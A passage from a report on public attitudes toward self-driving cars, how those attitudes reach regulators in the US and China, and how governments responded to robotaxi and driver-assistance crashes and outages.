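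People who overrate their own driving tend to demand more safety from self-driving cars, but correcting that overconfidence may not make them less strict. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. Those participants ranked their own driving 12 percentile points lower than the others did and demanded less safety from human drivers, but they didn't reliably demand less from self-driving cars.

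No one seems to have used Liu's method to make an estimate for Americans or Europeans. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, an engineering paper that adapts European rail rules to cars, takes the figure of four to five from a survey.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough for a police report per mile than human drivers in four cities. That makes Waymo about 3.1 times as safe by this measure, which would meet the average Chinese demand for injuries (2.4) but not for deaths (4.7). Very few of these crashes kill anyone, so measuring the difference in deaths takes far longer. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation,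 an American research institute, that proving a safety advantage takes billions of miles of driving. A government that required proof of a fourfold cut in deaths before deployment might therefore be requiring data that can only be collected after deployment.

Another RAND report, which both research teams discuss, estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that such cars would still crash often, which could frighten people off. They also don't want their own multiple written directly into law, because the cars need time on real roads to become that safe.

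### Do Chinese respondents accept more risk?

In the one direct comparison available, Liu, Wang and Vincent found that acceptance at the same death rate was about nine percentage points lower in China than in Korea, after controlling for the type of car. Half of the Korean sample would accept 2.2 deaths per million people a year from self-driving cars, compared with 0.5 for half of the Chinese sample. Chinese respondents were also stricter about human drivers, so the ratio of risk accepted from self-driving cars to risk accepted from human drivers was nearly the same in both countries.

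Neither sample represents its country. The Chinese respondents were young and well educated, but one would expect such people to be the keenest on new technology, so the make-up of the sample probably doesn't explain their strictness. The result also points in the opposite direction from the later Ipsos poll, in which Chinese respondents felt safer in self-driving cars than South Koreans did. The years between the surveys may explain some of the difference. People could also feel comfortable in the cars and still say that very few deaths are acceptable.

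However, the risk people say they would accept is a poor guide to the risk they live with. By the figures Liu, Wang and Vincent used, actual road deaths were about eight times the level that half of the Koreans would accept from human drivers, and about 90 times the level that half of the Chinese would accept, yet people in both countries still drive. The ratio between the levels accepted for self-driving and human-driven cars is probably more reliable than the levels themselves, because a habit of demanding impossibly low risk would affect answers about both. That ratio is nearly the same in China and Korea.

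The evidence that expected benefits lead people to accept automated cars is indirect. In *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Saravanos (2026) analysed what 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, including China, the United States, Germany and Japan, said about Level 3 cars. People were most likely to intend to use one if they expected it to be useful and enjoyable and thought that people who mattered to them would approve. Age, gender and experience with driver aids mattered much less. But the model doesn't include perceived risk, so it can't show that benefits matter more than danger. Saravanos also pooled the countries and didn't test whether drivers in China differ from those elsewhere.

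The studies that come closest to measuring risk tolerance don't support the claim that Chinese people tolerate more risk. The Melbourne team's explanation, expected benefit, fits the polls better.

### Blame after a crash

A safety multiple describes how safe a machine must be for people to accept it in advance. Once a machine has killed someone, people judge that particular crash, and even a car four times as safe as a human driver will still crash sometimes.

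Peng Liu led experiments in which participants read about crashes of partly automated cars, where either the automation or the human driver was at fault. According to the Society for Risk Analysis, participants blamed the automation and its maker more than a human who caused the same harm. When the automation was at fault, they also thought the victim deserved more compensation, and they judged the crash more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed.

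*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when cars break traffic rules for a good reason, such as straddling a solid line to let an ambulance through. Participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted the cars less. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. Some of the team's own earlier experiments hadn't found the extra blame.

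Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, got a different result with stories in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One drove, and the other was supposed to step in if needed. When the driver was doing fine and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the backup, and whether it was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

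In other stories both the human and the machine failed, because the driver in charge stayed on a deadly course and the backup did nothing. In the first two studies, with 786 and 382 participants, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale of blame and responsibility. The machine was blamed less because it shared the driving with a human. Its rating was 76 when it drove a fully automated car alone, 60 when it drove with a human as backup, and 49 when it was the backup. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the gap between human and machine was under three points in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

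These findings are partly compatible. Liu's participants judged crashes in which only one party was at fault, while Awad and colleagues found that people were lenient toward machines only when a human had also failed. But the two teams disagree about those single-fault crashes, because Liu found that people put extra blame on the machine and Awad and colleagues found no such effect.

If the leniency is real, it matters most for Level 2 cars, because when something goes wrong, the supervising driver has almost always failed too. A robotaxi has no driver to blame. The same public could therefore be forgiving toward makers of driver-assistance systems and severe toward robotaxi companies, even if it tolerates the same risk from both. Awad and colleagues worry that juries could let makers of shared-control cars off too easily, and suggest national safety rules to prevent it.

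Companies may also make the reaction worse by advertising safety. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator, because a device meant to protect them had caused the harm. A robotaxi advertised as saving lives could provoke the same resentment when it kills someone.

### The same multiple on dangerous roads

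Countries can apply the same safety multiple, such as demanding cars four times as safe as human drivers, and still allow very different numbers of deaths, because their current road death rates differ. Liu, Wang and Vincent quote a World Health Organization estimate, published in 2015, of 18.8 road deaths a year per 100,000 people in China, and a police figure of 8.5 for South Korea. The 2026 edition of the SDG Index, which scores countries on the UN's development goals, uses WHO data to put the average of the best performers at 3.

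| Country | Road deaths per 100,000 people | Deaths allowed with a multiple of 4 | Multiple needed to get down to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.8 | 4.7 | 25 |
| South Korea | 8.5 | 2.1 | 11 |
| Typical best performer | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |

A self-driving fleet that killed 4 people per 100,000 would pass in China but fail in Korea, and in the safest countries it would be more dangerous than the drivers it replaced. Judged by permits alone, China would seem more tolerant of risk, even though all these countries used the same *k*. China would also gain the most from approving such fleets. A fleet that just met its country's standard would prevent about 14 deaths per 100,000 people in China and about 2 in a typical best performer.

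The Chinese estimate is old. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) gives a 15 percent fall in deaths over the decade to 2021 in the Western Pacific, the WHO region that includes China. Lowering the Chinese rate by that much would still allow 4 deaths per 100,000, more than human drivers cause in the safest countries. A bigger simplification in the table is that machines take over all road traffic. WHO says that more than half of the people killed on the roads are outside cars, many of them on motorcycles, which a robotaxi fleet would only partly replace. The same software might well also crash more often on chaotic roads than on orderly ones.

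Ordinary people don't seem to reason this way. China's road death rate is more than twice Korea's, yet the Chinese respondents, who had just read their country's road statistics, accepted fewer deaths than the Koreans did. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, looked for the effect within the United States, using a national Pew sample. People who thought driving in their area was dangerous were slightly more favorable to AI drivers for that reason, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. If dangerous roads do make a country quicker to approve the cars, this is more likely because officials compare crash rates than because the public demands it.

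## How public attitudes reach regulators

Officials write the rules for driverless cars, and they can ignore public opinion unless something forces them to respond, such as an election, a city council with a veto, a jury, a drivers' union, or their own fear of being blamed.

### From opinion to rule

Elections are an imprecise way for voters to express their views on robotaxis. A voter picks one candidate to deal with taxes, crime, schools and other issues, so a governor can hold an unpopular view on driverless cars and lose few votes over it. The governor risks losing more votes if some people would switch candidates over this issue alone, as taxi drivers might but most passengers wouldn't.

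Some cities can restrict robotaxis. Pickar (2026), in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*, reports that a committee of Portland's city council debated in July 2026 whether to cap fleet sizes and whether the city wanted the cars at all. A local veto lets a few hostile cities keep robotaxis out even when the rest of the country allows them. Where cities have no such power, local hostility may have no effect.

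Lawsuits can turn public attitudes into limits on deployment without any new law. Jurors who blame a machine more than a human for the same crash, as Peng Liu's participants did, may award larger damages against its maker. The company or its insurer then has a reason to limit where the cars drive. Punitive damages are far more common in American courts than in European ones, so the same level of public anger could lead to very different costs for companies.

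Organised groups usually have more influence than the general public because each member has more at stake. A driver who could lose a livelihood is more likely to turn up to a hearing than a passenger who might save two dollars on a ride.

Officials may also act before the public gets angry. An official who approves a robotaxi service gets little credit for the crashes it prevents but a lot of blame for any it causes, so refusing or delaying approval can look safer for the official.

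### How New York turned the cars away

In January 2026 Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, proposed letting companies run robotaxi pilots outside New York City with no human operator in the car. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and that companies would have paid $1 million to take part. Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February. Newsday quotes her spokesman as saying "the support was not there".

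An odd alliance of labour unions, safety advocates and the Uber-backed Independent Drivers Guild opposed New York's robotaxi plan. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, objected that the cars could replace human workers, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*.

The timing puzzled some observers. As Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) points out, neither house of the legislature had yet responded to the budget, and outside opposition was far from its peak. It's hard to tell from outside whether Hochul was avoiding blame early or had counted votes and found too few.

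New York City, which the plan excluded, has also resisted robotaxis. Waymo's eight-car pilot there lapsed on 31 March, and Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, saw no sign that Mayor Zohran Mamdani was eager to revive it. By June Waymo was operating in ten other American cities, according to Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*. In September no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in New York State, and two legislators had introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright.

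Money may explain part of this. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent about $1.1 million lobbying New York State in the first half of 2026. Uber and a group it funds spent $13.8 million, mainly to promote changes to car insurance law, and got most of what they wanted. The group's political committee spent almost $12 million more supporting Governor Hochul's re-election. Waymo has since begun funding its own advocacy group, whose advisers include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department.

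Opponents of driverless taxis in Boston support a proposed ordinance that would keep the cars off the streets until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would then require a human safety operator in every vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2025). Four labour organisations would have seats on the committee advising the mayor on whether to allow the cars at all (Reason, 2025). One of them, the Teamsters union, helped form a coalition against Waymo and rallied for the ordinance (Teamsters, 2025). At the end of October 2025, councillors expected more hearings before a full vote, and Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reported that the text still needed work. Petersen's *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (2026) describes unions campaigning in neighbouring Cambridge a year later.

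The unions also raise safety concerns, but the study that Boston's ordinance calls for is about employment rather than crashes. A city whose residents were not very worried about crashes could pass the same ordinance.

### Going ahead despite opposition

In May 2026, about 100 people rallied outside Philadelphia's City Hall against the driverless cars on the city's streets. The council held a hearing, but WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026) reports that the city had little authority to regulate the cars.

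The Minneapolis city council passed rules for driverless vehicles, including a requirement for a human monitor in each car. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs. Mayor Jacob Frey called the rules a back-door ban and vetoed them. On 15 October 2026 the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, but it needed nine votes, so the rules failed despite majority support on the council (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Waymo was testing in the city with people behind the wheel and had not started taking customers (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

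These outcomes can be compared with opinion in each state, using a 2025 survey reported by Stanford HAI in which people said whether they expected federal regulation of AI to go too far or not far enough.

| State | Too far (%) | Not far enough (%) | What happened to robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31 | 36 | Governor dropped the plan; city pilot lapsed |
| Massachusetts | 24 | 44 | Boston ordinance awaiting more hearings in October 2025 |
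| Pennsylvania | 27 | 45 | Cars running in Philadelphia despite protests |
| Minnesota | 25 | 47 | Veto of Minneapolis rules survived |

The outcomes of these fights seem to have depended less on general opinion about AI than on how well drivers had organised and who had the authority to say no. New York turned the cars away, though it shares with Tennessee the highest level of worry about overregulation of any state. Opinion alone would have made it the least likely of the four to do so. The comparison is crude, since the survey didn't ask about cars and city residents may differ from the rest of their state.

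### Public anger without elections

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but local officials still worry about public anger. Their superiors decide their promotions and expect them to keep order, so a complaint threatens their careers when it might draw a crowd or reach those superiors.

For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments in China and randomly varied the wording. About a third of the counties answered an ordinary request. They were considerably more likely to answer when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to a higher level of government. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member didn't help.

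Censorship fits the same logic. King, Pan and Roberts found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) that censors left up many posts attacking the government but deleted posts that might lead people to gather in the streets. Leaders can then learn what annoys the public while making it harder for people to organise.

Neither study was about dangerous technology, so applying their findings to robotaxis takes some guesswork. They suggest that Chinese officials would react more to a sudden burst of anger than to a steady majority in a poll. The permit freeze after robotaxis failed in Wuhan may be an example, though regulators could also have acted on their own safety concerns. By this reasoning, a Chinese city might deploy robotaxis early because nobody is visibly angry, regardless of how much risk its residents would accept if asked.

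### What people in seven countries chose

The best evidence on what different publics want from AI rules is a conjoint experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

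Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Three pairs were about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, and each set began with a short account of AI's benefits and risks in that field. The proposals had three features that varied at random:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
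- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

Overall, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Government authority and international scope each raised that likelihood by about 3 points. The safety effect was 12 points in both the workplace and policing, and slightly larger in warfare.

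The 12-point figure understates the preference because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, about 43 percent of the total. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 61 percent of the time. For comparison, people chose the proposal that came first on the screen 56 percent of the time.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
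|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

In China the preference for safety wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). The survey wasn't too small to detect one, since its margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. The true effect is therefore probably below 3 points, far less than in the United States. Careless answers don't explain the weak result either, since 31 percent of Chinese respondents failed an attention check, compared with 44 percent of Americans. India's result is less certain, and more than half of the Indian sample failed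 the check. When Lundgren and Tallberg remove the survey weights, the preference for safety is significant in both countries, so a small preference probably exists in each.

Agreement that AI requires regulation was higher in China than anywhere else. One likely reason is that people can support regulation without wanting caution. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government over firms, and they may have wanted the state to direct AI's development rather than slow it down. They also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how people use rating scales. After adjustment for age, education, income and several attitudes, Chinese support for regulation is 0.3 points below British support, so China's first place in the unadjusted results is weak evidence that its public favors regulation more.

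The experiment didn't measure whether Chinese people tolerate more risk, because respondents never learned how much danger or how much innovation a proposal would bring. People who saw AI as risky put more weight on safety, and Chinese respondents were the most optimistic of the seven groups, so lower risk perception probably explains some of the gap. The experiment's three fields also didn't include cars.

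### Is policy out of step with citizens?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They consider the European Union's approach the closest to what people want and the American approach the furthest, even from what Americans want.

By their estimates, Americans would choose a proposal that combined safety, government authority and international rules about 60 percent of the time. They would choose one that put innovation first and left national rules to technology firms about 40 percent of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg see current US policy as roughly the second proposal. Almost all of this mismatch between policy and public preference comes from the policy's purpose. Changing only the second proposal's aim to safety would raise its figure to 57 percent, so Americans seem to object much more to the focus on innovation than to technology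 firms running the policy.

By the same calculation, the Chinese government is closer to its public than the American government is, even though Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. They would choose innovation-first rules under national government authority 57 percent of the time, only about a point less than their favourite combination. Lundgren and Tallberg describe Chinese policy as out of line with public opinion on whether rules should be national or international, but they compare it with opinion across all seven countries, and the Chinese preferred national rules. The Chinese government is close to its public either because it responds to opinion or because it shapes it.

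The mismatch looks smaller in the ratings than in the choices. Across the seven countries, the least popular combination would score about 4.5 out of 7 and the most popular about 4.8. People show a preference when they must pick one of two proposals, but most of them don't seem to find the other one objectionable.

The answers also depend on the wording. English, Posthofen and colleagues, in a study for the pollster YouGov, found majorities in favour of effective regulation, even if it slows AI down, in every country they surveyed, which did not include China. But in an Ipsos and Google survey that Stanford HAI cites, 58 percent of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI than to protect industries through regulation. In Germany 63 percent chose innovation, although Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety in the conjoint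 experiment. People plausibly want both medical advances and protection from harm, and they will answer differently if a survey mentions medicine than if it offers "innovation" in the abstract.

Forty-one percent of Americans expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, while 27 percent expected it to go too far. The first group was larger in every state, but more than a third weren't sure. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the 2025 Ipsos survey, so many people who want tighter rules may doubt that the federal government would write good ones.

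Preferences like these probably wouldn't decide an election. The experiment left out everything else a voter cares about, and it measured which proposal people preferred, not whether they would change their vote to get it. The parties' supporters also have similar views, with 45 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans expecting too little regulation, so the issue is unlikely to feature much in a contest between the parties. The preferences probably matter more when AI causes problems locally, as it did in the American fights over data centres.

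### Do elites count for more?

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among the elite group, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If officials listen mostly to people like these, policy could favour innovation more than the public does, even when officials take opinion into account.

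This gap may be partly an artefact. The analysis wasn't pre-registered, and Lundgren and Tallberg mention no adjustment for country. Their samples in India and China had a much larger share of high-income people (48 and 35 percent) than those in Britain, Germany and the United States (about 13 percent each). The elite group therefore probably includes disproportionately many Indian and Chinese respondents, who put little weight on safety whatever their social position. China's strong preference for government authority would also push the other result in the direction they found.

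In American data, 46 percent of college graduates expected federal rules not to go far enough, compared with 34 percent of people with a high school education or less. The data don't show educated people wanting less regulation, though much of the difference arises because less educated people were more often unsure.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether elites get their way more often than average citizens. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that the views of economic elites and organised interest groups predicted what the US government did, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied that the rich and the middle class agree on about nine policies in ten, and that when they disagree, the rich win only slightly more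 than half the time.

Elites and the public may disagree widely about AI. Stanford HAI reports that 73 percent of American AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. Governments are most likely to consult these experts before writing a rule, though they aren't the economic elite that Gilens and Page had in mind.

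## What governments did after self-driving failures

If countries where the public is more accepting of self-driving cars have looser rules, their governments should also respond more mildly to failures. A government whose citizens feel comfortable around driverless cars could wait for an investigation and let other companies keep operating, while one with nervous citizens would be under pressure to act quickly and restrict other companies too. In Ipsos's late-2025 survey, China scored +39 on feeling safe in a self-driving car, Japan −4 and the United States −25. On that basis, China should respond most mildly of the three and the United States most harshly.

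This section compares the cases by the harm done, the days until the government responded, who had to stop, how widely the stop applied and how long it lasted. An order, a formal investigation or an official demand on companies counts as a response, but police clearing the road does not.

### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

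The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. When it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed braking by one second.

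Uber stopped testing in all its cities the day after its fatal crash in Arizona. On 26 March 2018, eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, barred the company indefinitely from testing in the state. Ducey had courted Uber in 2016, when it left San Francisco over a permit dispute. The NTSB later listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the death. Uber closed its Arizona programme that May, resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December and sold its self-driving unit two years later. Prosecutors didn't charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

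Arizona's ban covered only Uber, and the state stayed open to self-driving cars even though Americans had become more nervous about them. Waymo kept driving and began charging passengers in the Phoenix suburbs that December. Shortly after the crash, the motoring club AAA found that 73 percent of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from 63 percent in late 2017.

### What Cruise left out

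On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and its software misclassified the collision as one, so it then drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

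Cruise staff met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said the footage had ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise insisted it had shown everything. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the full video. A bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise told them about it, although more than 100 employees already knew. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators rather than a plan to deceive.

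That account doesn't easily explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.

The California DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. Cruise returned to some cities with human drivers in 2024 but never regained its California driverless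 permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited cost and competition, so the suspension may not have been decisive, but Cruise had lost more than a year to rivals such as Waymo, which kept its permits and drove the same streets throughout.

### Recalls that leave the cars running

Since then, most American cases have involved Waymo and caused far less harm. NHTSA's usual tool is the recall, in which a company reports a safety defect and fixes it. For a robotaxi, the fix is generally a software update, so a company can recall every car it owns without taking any off the road. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025, for example, because earlier software had let them hit gates and chains.

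Problems with school buses have lasted longer. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, about four weeks after a Waymo failed to stop for one in Atlanta. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week (Brady, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had promised a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

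Waymo filed a recall in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off before the bus driver had switched off the lights or folded in the stop sign. Waymo reported no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said all its cars had the new software (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

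The fix may have lowered the rate of violations, even though most of them happened after it. A growing fleet drove for nearly a year after the fix, so even a much lower rate could have produced that many. Still, the cars kept illegally passing school buses while NHTSA let them carry passengers.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 stalled Waymo's cars at intersections and held up traffic. By Waymo's account, the cars could handle dead traffic lights but sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and the requests piled up. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. State officials looked into the outage but didn't order the cars off the road. A month later, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, and Waymo kept operating.

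The next recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road that it couldn't cross. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that Waymo further limited where they could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

California's DMV took much firmer action on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. On 5 November, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and video of it spread widely online (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Waymo said the construction-zone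 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

The DMV had dealt with the same problem before, after Waymos entered construction zones on 18 May. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesman as saying that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo withdrew from freeways in all its markets, although the DMV's order applied only in California.

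Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. When Waymo announced the recalls, it had already installed the fix for police-directed intersections but was still working on the one for closed freeway lanes (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026).

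### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China, and caught fire. Three university students died. The car had been steering itself at 116 km/h on a Level 2 system. According to Xiaomi's data, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over, but only a few seconds before impact. The last speed recorded before the crash was about 97 km/h.

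The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates carmakers, called in nearly 60 industry representatives on 16 April, 18 days after the crash. According to its public summary, the ministry told companies not to exaggerate what their systems could do. Journalists who saw a transcript reported that it also told advertisers to replace terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" with "combined driver assistance", and told carmakers to stop testing unfinished features on customers. That September, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s to improve how their driver-assistance system handled unusual situations on highways.

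The new limits came partly from a notice that regulators had issued in February 2025, a month before the crash, to tighten control over driver-assistance features and software updates. The April meeting was partly about carrying out that notice. The deaths probably sped up and sharpened a policy already under way.

China moved quickly by American standards. California's DMV accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and didn't rule against the company until December 2025. China instructed its whole industry on the same subject in under three weeks, though neither government made drivers stop using the systems.

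### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan, in central China, began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that driverless taxis were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, which is run by the technology company Baidu. In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media said some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

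Passengers had very different experiences with the emergency system. The screen in one stopped car showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button, got through within seconds, was told that the network had failed, and left with the offer of a refund (FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026)). In another car the system cut off every emergency call, and the passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

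Nobody appears to have been hurt when Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan. Police said so in the early hours of 1 April, and *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, repeated it two days later. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) reports that videos showed other vehicles hitting stalled robotaxis from behind. Police wrote their notice within hours, so they could have missed a minor injury from one of these collisions, but a serious one would have been hard to overlook.

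The official explanation is still a suspected "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary marking 100 days since the outage, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were, as their software prescribes. This fits what the first passenger heard about the network, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it. On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the findings would be made public. FintecDaily reports that by September Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

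Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the Wuhan service had stopped. On 14 April, officials from the three ministries responsible for industry, police and transport told local governments across the country to inspect their test programmes and strengthen safety supervision. Hunan Provincial Government's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026) carries the notice, which refers only to "recent safety events" and doesn't mention Baidu or a freeze.

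Bloomberg reported the permit freeze on 29 April, citing people familiar with the matter, and The Star reprinted the report as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Under the reported freeze, no company could add robotaxis to its fleet, start a new test or enter a new city. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and none of the three ministries answered either agency's questions. Pony AI and WeRide, Baidu's main rivals, said their existing services were running normally.

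The freeze also ended quietly. Bloomberg reported on 24 July that officials in some cities were issuing permits again after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026)). One of the first went to Momenta, another self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had been posting pictures of Apollo Go cars on the road, some with safety drivers, since early July. By 3 August people could book the cars again in three districts. FintecDaily describes these as suburban areas away from the busiest streets, and says customers in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

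The national freeze lasted about three months and the halt in Wuhan about four. The exact length of the freeze is unknown because the government never announced when it began or ended.

### A bicycle in Eiheiji

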